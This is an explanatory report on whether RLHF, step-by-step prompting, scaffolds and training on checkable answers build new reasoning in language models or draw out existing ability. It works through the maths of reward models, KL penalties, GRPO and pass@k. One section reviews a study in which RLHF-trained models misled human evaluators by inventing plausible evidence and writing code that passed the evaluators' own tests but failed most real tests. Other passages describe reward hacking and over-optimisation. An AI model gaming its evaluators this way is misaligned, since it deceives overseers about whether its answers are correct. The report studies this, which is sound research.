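# Human feedback, prompting and chained model calls as routes to general reasoning in language models

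## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long and expensive first stage in which developers adjust the network until it predicts well across trillions of words. Developers can improve a model by enlarging the network and pretraining it on more text. Three other methods keep the network the same size. Developers can train the pretrained network further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers to make them more frequent. Users can word a prompt so that the model works in steps. Programmers can write software that calls the model many times and combines the results.

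All three methods can raise scores on tests of reasoning, sometimes by a lot. The dispute is over whether they can build abilities that pretraining did not supply or only make better use of those it did. If they can build new abilities, a laboratory might get a generational jump (a gain as large and as broad as the one between successive flagship models) out of a network it already owns. Otherwise, pretraining limits how much they can improve a model.

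### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words and sometimes fragments. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, an introduction for researchers, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the network computes a score z for every token in that vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The standard formula, which appears for instance in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025), is

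$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where T is the temperature, a setting the user can often choose. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the model emits an end marker or hits a length limit. Drawing tokens in this way is called sampling.

A small word problem, slightly longer than one Barolo uses, shows what temperature does. Roger has 5 balls. He buys 2 boxes of 3 balls each and gives 4 balls away. How many does he have? The answer is 7. Suppose, for illustration, that the network is asked for only a number and gives a score of 2 to "11" (which forgets the gift), 1 to "7" and 0 to "3" (which mistakes boxes for balls), and that all other answers have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "11" 67% of the time and "7" 24% of the time. At 0.5 the shares are 87%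 and 12%; at 2 they are 51% and 31%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, gives "11" every time. So the same network, with the same parameters, can fail every time or succeed on almost a third of its tries, depending on a setting outside it.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account in one call, including the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far. Its parameters do not change while it is in use, so apart from what the model learned in training, only text in the window can influence the next token. Windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to as many as a million, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), but models use distant text less reliably than nearby text.

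Pretraining alone yields a base model, which treats an instruction as more text to continue. Given an exam question, it may well add a second exam question. Post-training covers all the training that follows, and it changes the same probabilities that pretraining set. It usually begins with examples of instructions paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, used roughly 13,000 such demonstrations, according to Barolo. Reinforcement learning typically comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as a known answer or a test that a piece of code must pass.

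### One problem, four ways

If the user asks only for Roger's total, the model has to answer in a single token. Barolo attributes models' earlier failures on such problems to their architecture. A model runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can do only a little computation before an immediate answer.

A step-by-step prompt lets the model do more computation before it answers, without changing its parameters. The user adds a worked example or asks for the reasoning first, and the model writes something like "two boxes of three make 6, 5 plus 6 is 11, 11 minus 4 is 7." This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Each step is easier to predict than the whole solution, and once the subtotal 11 is in the context window, the next step can use it.

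A model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers writes such steps even when given a plain prompt. During training it produced many attempts at problems with known solutions, a program compared each final answer with the right one, and its parameters were adjusted to make successful attempts more probable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with its reinforcement-trained counterpart on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The trained model consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem" and used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, against 0.3 for the base model.

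A program could handle the Roger problem with several calls to the model. The first asks the model to list the quantities and what happens to them. The second asks for the number of balls in the boxes. Instead of answering directly, the model may emit a structured request for a calculator, which the program runs before pasting the result into the next prompt. A third call combines the parts. A fourth gives the model the problem and the proposed answer and asks it to look for a mistake. If this check finds that the answer leaves out the gift, the program sends the work back. The prompts and code that determine the model's input, which tools it has and when it runs again make up the scaffold, and a score from such a run measures the model and scaffold together. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls the scaffold a harness and gives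 the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness".

We separate the routes for convenience, but one system can combine them. A current coding assistant may well use a model trained with reinforcement learning, a prompt with instructions to plan, and a scaffold that runs the tests. This is one reason it is hard to tell where its successes come from.

### What would count as general reasoning

In this report, general reasoning means solving unfamiliar problems in many domains by combining known operations, without training on that kind of problem. This definition is narrower than common usage, which covers anything from passing exams to thinking like a person and is too loose to test by experiment. If a model has trained on ten thousand puzzles about balls and boxes, solving another is weak evidence of general reasoning. It would be stronger evidence if the model applied the same multiplication,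 addition and subtraction, in an order it had not seen, to a hospital's stock of medicines.

Problems can be unfamiliar to different degrees. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) separates three kinds of test problem: those that follow trained patterns, those that recombine trained parts in new ways, and those that need a relation the model never used in multi-step reasoning during training. (The model may know from pretraining what an advisor is without having had to chain "advisor of" with other facts.) *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, makes a related distinction between extending a known method to larger instances and combining two skills. Its tests of combined skills are designed so that each skill appears separately in training and mechanically applying one after the other does not solve the problem. Success on these tests comes close to meeting the definition and is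 stronger evidence than success on a longer version of a familiar puzzle.

*General365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) addresses the demand for many domains with 365 problems that need only school-level knowledge, plus 1,095 variants. They cover eight kinds of difficulty, such as interlocking constraints, misleading wording and choosing the best strategy. The best of 26 models, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 62.8% in April 2026. Because leading models score almost perfectly in mathematics and physics, the team concluded that reasoning ability depends heavily on domain. That conclusion is less secure than it seems, because the team had removed problems that top models solved easily, which partly accounts for the lowish score. The mathematics and physics contests were not filtered this way, so the gap reflects filtering more than domain. Stronger models have also appeared since, but the test remains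 a decent template for what "many domains" could mean in practice.

The last part of the definition is the hardest to verify. Commercial developers disclose little about their training data, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that pretraining corpora now include so much of the internet that they can contain test questions. Much of the cleanest evidence therefore comes from small models and artificial puzzles, where experimenters control all the training data. It is unclear how far these results apply to the systems people use.

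The definition does not require new operations, so anyone who thinks real reasoning includes inventing a concept nobody supplied will find it too weak.

### Drawing out an ability or acquiring one

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, while acquisition means giving it a new one through training. The invented scores for Roger's problem show why there is no clean line between the two. At a temperature of 1, the model gives the right number 24% of the time, so eight independent tries have about an 89% chance of including at least one correct answer. Whether the model seems to have the ability depends on how many attempts it gets. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

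Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the point a mathematical form. Much reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers and penalises it for drifting from the model it started as. If p₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of such training is

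$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Training rescales the probabilities the model already assigns to its answers. With a reward of 1 for "7", 0 for anything else and β at 0.5, the share of correct answers rises from 24% to 71%. That would look like a breakthrough on a single-attempt test, although the model could already produce the answer before training. An answer with a starting probability of one in a million rises to about seven in a million, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

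In practice, softmax almost never assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero, so "possible in principle" is too loose a test of what a model can already do. Li and Liu propose asking what a model can reach within a finite budget of attempts and search. They call it elicitation when training makes answers within that reach more frequent, and creation when training extends the reach, which they expect mainly where training adds search, tools or new information. Their position paper reports no experiments and offers no unique way to measure the boundary, but its definition implies that a claim of new ability is incomplete without a stated budget.

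Whether reinforcement learning appears to teach a model new abilities can depend on how many attempts the base model is allowed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level word problems that a small mathematics model got wrong under greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model solved 23.5% of them on one attempt and all 29 within 64, so the apparent gain disappears with the larger budget. *KARL* (2026) reports that its trained agent, a model that acts through tools, did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. The paper interprets this as new ability and also reports that training led to solutions for previously unsolved prompts. But a base model that fails sixteen times might succeed on the fortieth attempt. With 64 attempts, however, a model can also reach a correct answer through luck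 or faulty reasoning, especially when the answer is a small whole number.

Elicitation can also require very little intervention. Zhang and colleagues forced their base model to begin each response with the single word "Alright" and did not intervene further. Its single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the reinforcement-trained model's 19.3%. That one word could hardly have taught the model mathematics. The remaining two thirds of the gain are harder to classify, because the researchers recovered most of it only when they also borrowed later word choices from the trained model.

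### Three answers, and a question that has moved

One view is that human feedback, prompting and chained model calls only draw out abilities the model learned in pretraining. Another is that they can build new abilities from existing ones. The most sceptical view is that language models cannot reach general reasoning by any of these routes.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, supports the elicitation view. Reinforcement learning raised a model's single-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) supports the constructive view. In its experiments with tool use, the trained agent's lead over its base model widened as the number of attempts grew. These two findings need not conflict. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training,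 and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only where pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

The sceptical claim is the hardest to test, since no list of failures proves that a later model must fail too. Sceptics can point to poor transfer. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained on formal data-structure problems improved only modestly when the same problems were reworded as stories about patients booking appointments or spaceships crossing a galaxy. This counts against the claim that models already reason generally, but it is far from proving that these methods cannot lead to general reasoning.

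A few years ago, the question could have been about human ratings alone, because RLHF was the familiar form of reinforcement learning for language models. Its reward tracks what raters prefer, and a rater who cannot follow a proof may prefer a confident wrong one. An automatic check does not depend on how confident an answer sounds, and it lets a model try thousands of problems without a person reading the attempts. Zhang and colleagues describe training on checkable answers as a standard way to turn a pretrained model into a strong mathematical reasoner, and Barolo attributes the current generation of reasoning models to it. The question now needs to cover both kinds of training, because checkable answers are behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and code, but many problems outside those fields have no answer that a program can check.

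## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what it trains

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used RLHF to train agents on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. They showed people pairs of short clips, fitted a reward function to their choices and trained the agents on it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the far larger original GPT-3. That result helped make RLHF a standard part of post-training, but people can prefer a model's answers without the model reasoning any better.

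### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually start from a model they have already trained on example responses, called the reference model. They collect two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker Nvidia, used about 82,000 such pairs, roughly 46,000 of them from public preference datasets. The team generated the rest with language models, so some of the "human" feedback in modern RLHF is synthetic. For each generated pair, a weaker model answered the prompt, a stronger one answered a slightly off-topic version of it, and the weaker model's answer counted as the better one.

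Nobody can rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for the raters. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula links these numbers to choices:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

If two answers have the same score, the formula predicts that raters will split 50-50. It predicts that an answer scoring one point higher than another will win 73% of comparisons, and that one scoring two points higher will win 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Only differences in score matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions.

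Correctness doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation, so a reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly will reproduce their mistakes too.

### Maximising reward without drifting too far

The last step trains the language model against the reward model. In the standard version, developers maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let p₀(y) be the reference model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, and q(y) the trained model's. The objective is

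$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets how large the penalty is for a given difference.

A little algebra gives the best possible q. Define

$$Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad q^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

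Substituting these into the objective turns it into

$$J(q) = \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{q^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on q. The sum is another KL divergence, which can't be negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the optimum. It is the rescaling rule that Li and Liu rely on, with Z making the probabilities add up to one. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, state the same result with β set to 1. Their version is equally general because dividing every reward by β has the same effect.

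Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. If β is 0.5, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 7.4 and 54.6.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

C, the best-rated answer, becomes about 26 times as common but is still the least likely of the three. Always giving C would earn a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.3, which is worse than leaving the model alone. With β at 0.25, C's share rises to 84%.

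Real training only approximates this optimum. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues sampled eight responses, scored them, subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation. They adjusted the network's parameters to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely, a method known as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). They also dropped the KL penalty. With β at zero, the optimum would put all the probability on the top-scoring answer, so only the limited amount of training kept their model from reaching that point. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), used a penalty again, with a weight of 0.03, to protect the model's other abilities, and ran RLHF for about 30 steps, compared with about 800 for the earlier model.

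Solving the closed form for the reward gives β ln(q/p₀) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A known weakness of DPO is that training can lower the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*).

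### Can RLHF exceed the model it starts from?

We can add a fourth answer, D, to the example. D is the only correct answer, and the reference model gives it with a probability of one in a billion. If the reward model gives D a score of 2, the same as C, its probability rises to about 26 in a billion at the optimum. A user would then need about 27 million attempts for a 50% chance of seeing D at least once.

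In theory, a higher reward would help D, but to match A's original weight of 0.90, D would need a lead of about 10.3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that lead means raters would choose A over D about three times in 100,000. But training can only reward answers that the model produces. The RLHF run in *Nemotron-Cascade* produced around 820,000 responses (800 steps, 128 prompts a step, eight responses each). Even if all of them had been responses to this one question, the chance of D appearing at least once, at its starting probability, would have been below one in a thousand.

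Lv and colleagues make the much stronger claim that RLHF cannot give a model reasoning abilities beyond those of its base model, which they present as a corollary of their mathematics. The proof depends on defining a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability other than zero. RLHF can't raise a probability from zero, so it can't add a capacity that the base model lacked.

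The deduction is valid, but it rules out almost nothing, because a softmax almost never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each about equally likely, produces any particular ten-token answer with a probability of about one in 10⁵⁰. Under the definition, that network already has the capacity to answer every question that has a ten-token answer, so no method, including RLHF, could exceed the base model in this sense.

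Adding a sampling budget, as Li and Liu propose, makes the claim testable. Suppose C is the correct answer. With four attempts, the model finds C 4% of the time before training and 70% of the time afterwards, so RLHF has greatly extended what it can do on that budget. With 500 attempts, the reference model finds C more than 99% of the time, so RLHF adds almost nothing. If D is the correct answer, neither model finds it on either budget.

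Two practical details complicate this, with opposite effects. First, software often excludes unlikely tokens before sampling one. Wang and colleagues sampled from only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so some answers had zero probability during their training, even though the network itself gave them a nonzero probability. Second, the formula handles each answer separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for everything it writes. Rewarding tidy, complete answers to questions about cooking might change how the model writes a proof. An answer that never came up in training can therefore become more likely than the formula would suggest, though how much this matters is an empirical question.

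### Exams, mathematics and code

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams written for people. The average scores were almost the same. This is decent evidence that RLHF added little knowledge, but weaker evidence about its effect on reasoning, because multiple-choice exams give little credit for carrying a long solution through to the end.

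*Nemotron-Cascade* tested RLHF on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues began with pretrained Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters and trained them on example responses, many written by a much larger reasoning model. They then applied RLHF, before any reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Maths and code scores rose even though the team had removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF data. The table gives single-attempt scores for the versions that always write out a chain of thought.

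| Test | 8B before RLHF | 8B after | 14B before RLHF | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests, judged by another model) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 93.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 38.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
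| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64.2 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 83.6 | 83.9 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| IFEval (exact instructions, such as word limits) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 56.2 |

After training on example responses, the 14B model gained another 11.5 points on LiveCodeBench v6, finishing post-training at 74.6. RLHF added 9.2 of those points, and all the later stages, including the ones devoted to mathematics and code, added 2.3. This is partly because whichever stage goes first has the most obvious faults to fix, but the gain from RLHF is still surprisingly large for training on general chat.

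Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement from RLHF to shorter, less repetitive responses. Their models had learned long chains of thought from the example responses and tended to ramble. At that stage, small and medium-sized models left 15% to 20% of their AIME answers unfinished within 32,000 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, RLHF sharply reduced the number of reasoning tokens while accuracy rose at every level of difficulty. Wasting fewer tokens makes a model more likely to finish within the limit.

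The team's reward calculation fits this explanation well. The reward model scored only the final summary, not the chain of thought before it. If a response hit the limit of 12,000 tokens before reaching a summary, the reward model scored the whole unfinished text, usually giving it a low score. A separate penalty applied to responses that mixed languages. Nothing else in the reward bore directly on the reasoning. The training could favour chains of thought that led to good summaries, but it couldn't mark individual steps right or wrong, and it included no maths problems.

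So most of the gain looks like elicitation, meaning that the model could already solve many of these problems but failed because its answers rambled. The flat MMLU scores support this and agree with OpenAI's exam result, because a multiple-choice answer has little rambling to cut. Elicitation doesn't explain why programming gained about three times as much as AIME 2025 for the 8B model and 13 times as much for the 14B, since both tests call for long reasoning. Wang and colleagues didn't report how often the models solved problems within many attempts before and after RLHF, nor did they run a version that only penalised length. Either experiment would help show whether RLHF made the models more capable or only made their answers more concise.

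RLHF lowered the 8B model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, by more than 20 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model, which favours qualities that people like but that can conflict with a strict word limit. A later stage with automatic checks raised the score to 83.3, but lowered the scores on ArenaHard by 3.6 points and AIME 2025 by 2.8.

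*Nemotron-Cascade 2* put RLHF after the training on exact instructions instead, and reported no harm to other abilities. It doesn't give separate maths or code scores for the RLHF stage, so it neither confirms nor undermines the earlier surprising result. It reports a trial run of 160 RLHF steps in which the score for hard prompts rose from 71.5 to 80.7. The score for creative writing, where quality is closest to being purely a matter of preference, rose more, from 40.6 to 71.2.

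### What raters can't check

If RLHF trains whatever raters reward, its results depend on what raters notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators on tasks with known answers. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model fitted to ratings for that task, and another with a reward model fitted to general chat preferences. In a programming task, a different model wrote Python programs. To imitate hurried raters, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program, the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

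The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Their approval rate was 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points higher for the model's answers after RLHF, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. On questions that both versions got wrong, Wen and colleagues found that approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

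The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators found it easier to fault. When the team instead trained on true correctness, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests the reward caused the problem, since the training method worked well enough with a good reward.

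These results are less solid than they look, though they became a standard warning about RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the software cut them to fewer than 500 during training. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they estimated that this left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was true. In their own runs, the trained model ended up giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

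They then repaired the set-up that used the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which has a longer context window, gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. To separate the causes, they cut the story again but kept the newer model. Accuracy fell back to near chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness as it had in the original.

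The criticism also has limits. The reviewers repaired one of three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. One of the original researchers told them that the team had withheld the story deliberately, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. For the programming task, the reviewers found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun the training. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

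Wen's percentages are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally let the reward model see the material it is judging. But they do show that when the judge can't check the answers, training improves the model's arguments but not its accuracy. In the other study, where the judge could check, much the same procedure raised accuracy by 23 points. People who rate a difficult proof may well be closer to the judge that couldn't see the story.

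A reward model can also fail where a person wouldn't. Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward after the quality it stands for has stalled or begun to fall. Lowering β makes training push harder for reward, which amplifies the reward model's errors. If the reward model scores an answer one point too high, the formula for the optimum multiplies that answer's odds by an extra factor of 7.4 at a β of 0.5, and 55 at a β of 0.25.

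Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained one 7B language model against reward models of several sizes. With the smallest reward model, also 7B, the reward rose mainly because responses got longer, and the ArenaHard score was noticeably lower after correcting for style. With a 72B reward model, response length stayed steady and AIME 2025 accuracy ended about three points higher. Training with the small reward model also tended to collapse. By averaging the training signal over whole responses and squeezing the rewards into a fixed range, the team extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. Over those added steps, ArenaHard rose from 46.6 to 50.8, while AIME 2025 fell from 52.6 to 51.2.

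Training on more prompts wouldn't correct a faulty reward. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap between a model's performance on its n training prompts and on new ones shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Their proof assumes that the reward is correct for every answer. If it isn't, more prompts would just make the model repeat the reward's fault more reliably on prompts it hasn't seen.

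This is why Wang and colleagues excluded maths prompts from RLHF. When they included them in an early experiment, AIME 2025 accuracy fell by 2%. Their 72B reward model improved chat and, indirectly, programming, but they didn't trust it to judge maths solutions as reliably as an automatic check.

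## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answers. In the simplest version, the program returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training on such rewards, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), spread quickly after OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024. OpenAI published few details of the training, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released a model of similar strength that anyone could download.

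### Why DeepSeek dropped the reward model

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual training on example responses. Half of the reward was for a correct final answer and half was for putting the reasoning in a marked-off block before the answer. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning made sense. DeepSeek ruled out learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen language models exploit them in large training runs, a problem called reward hacking. Retraining a reward model to counter this would also have taken a lot of computing time.

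R1-Zero's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Nobody had given the model examples of reflection, but its responses grew much longer, and at one point it abruptly began to write "wait" more often while rechecking its work. Part of the improvement came from allowing longer responses. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the length limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

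R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and it was weaker at writing and general questions. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added training on example responses and brought back a reward model for requests that no program can check. DeepSeek used those preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

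### How GRPO turns scores into training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, which Nvidia's team also used for RLHF. An earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced it as a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that uses fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of several answers to the same question. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this cuts the number of model copies in memory from three to two, but developers usually have to sample many more answers per question.

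For a group of G answers with scores r, the advantage of answer i is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and the others have −0.26. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when fewer of the answers are correct.

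Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and so the same push up or down in probability. A pointless detour in a correct solution gains as much as the step that solved the problem. To prevent lurches, GRPO limits how much credit a token can earn from a single batch. If ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

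minus a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. With ε at 0.2, a token in a good answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for the first reinforcement stage of R1, which is very permissive, because lower values had cut off learning for many tokens. It also used a KL weight of only 0.001, against 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one success in 15% of its groups of 16. At a success rate of 0.1%, that falls to 1.6%. GRPO therefore works mainly on problems that the model already solves occasionally. This is the practical counterpart of the RLHF optimum, which rescales the starting model's probabilities. But training on easier problems can raise the model's success rate on a harder one enough for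 it to start learning from that problem too.

### Counting successes over many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they record n attempts, of which c succeed. Putting c/n in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. The standard unbiased estimate is

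$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick k of the recorded attempts, and the numerator counts the picks in which every attempt failed. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible picks contain no success. The estimate is therefore 77.8%, whereas substituting c/n would give 67.2%. Researchers then average the estimates over all the problems in a test.

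An invented test with two problems shows how this measure can reverse a ranking.

| Model | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@21 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 50.3% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50.0% | 50% |

The trained model's average success rate on one attempt is about 13 times the base model's, but the base model overtakes it at the 21st attempt. After training, the model solves the first problem on most attempts but can no longer solve the second. The trained model is therefore better for someone who wants one answer, while the base model is better for someone who can easily check answers and run 256 attempts.

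The zero in the table is exact because it is a made-up number. A real experiment can't show that a success rate is zero, since a model that fails 256 times in a row might still have a success rate of up to about 1%. If the trained model's true success rate on the second problem were 0.1%, it would have a 23% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts and a 98% chance within 4,000.

### The crossing curves

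In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this reversal in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained with RLVR. The six mathematics tests ranged from the school word problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024, with MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad and AMC23 in between. For code, they tested a 7B and a 14B model, mainly on LiveCodeBench, and for problems with images they used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings.

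The trained models scored higher at small k. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually passed them. On Minerva, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two models with strong AIME results led their base models by nearly 30 points at first but fell behind as k grew.

The lists of solved problems fit the same account. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not solve. The team also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found them typical of the base model's more probable responses. This is weak evidence because the team checked only two problems.

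Longer training made the pattern clearer. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
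| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

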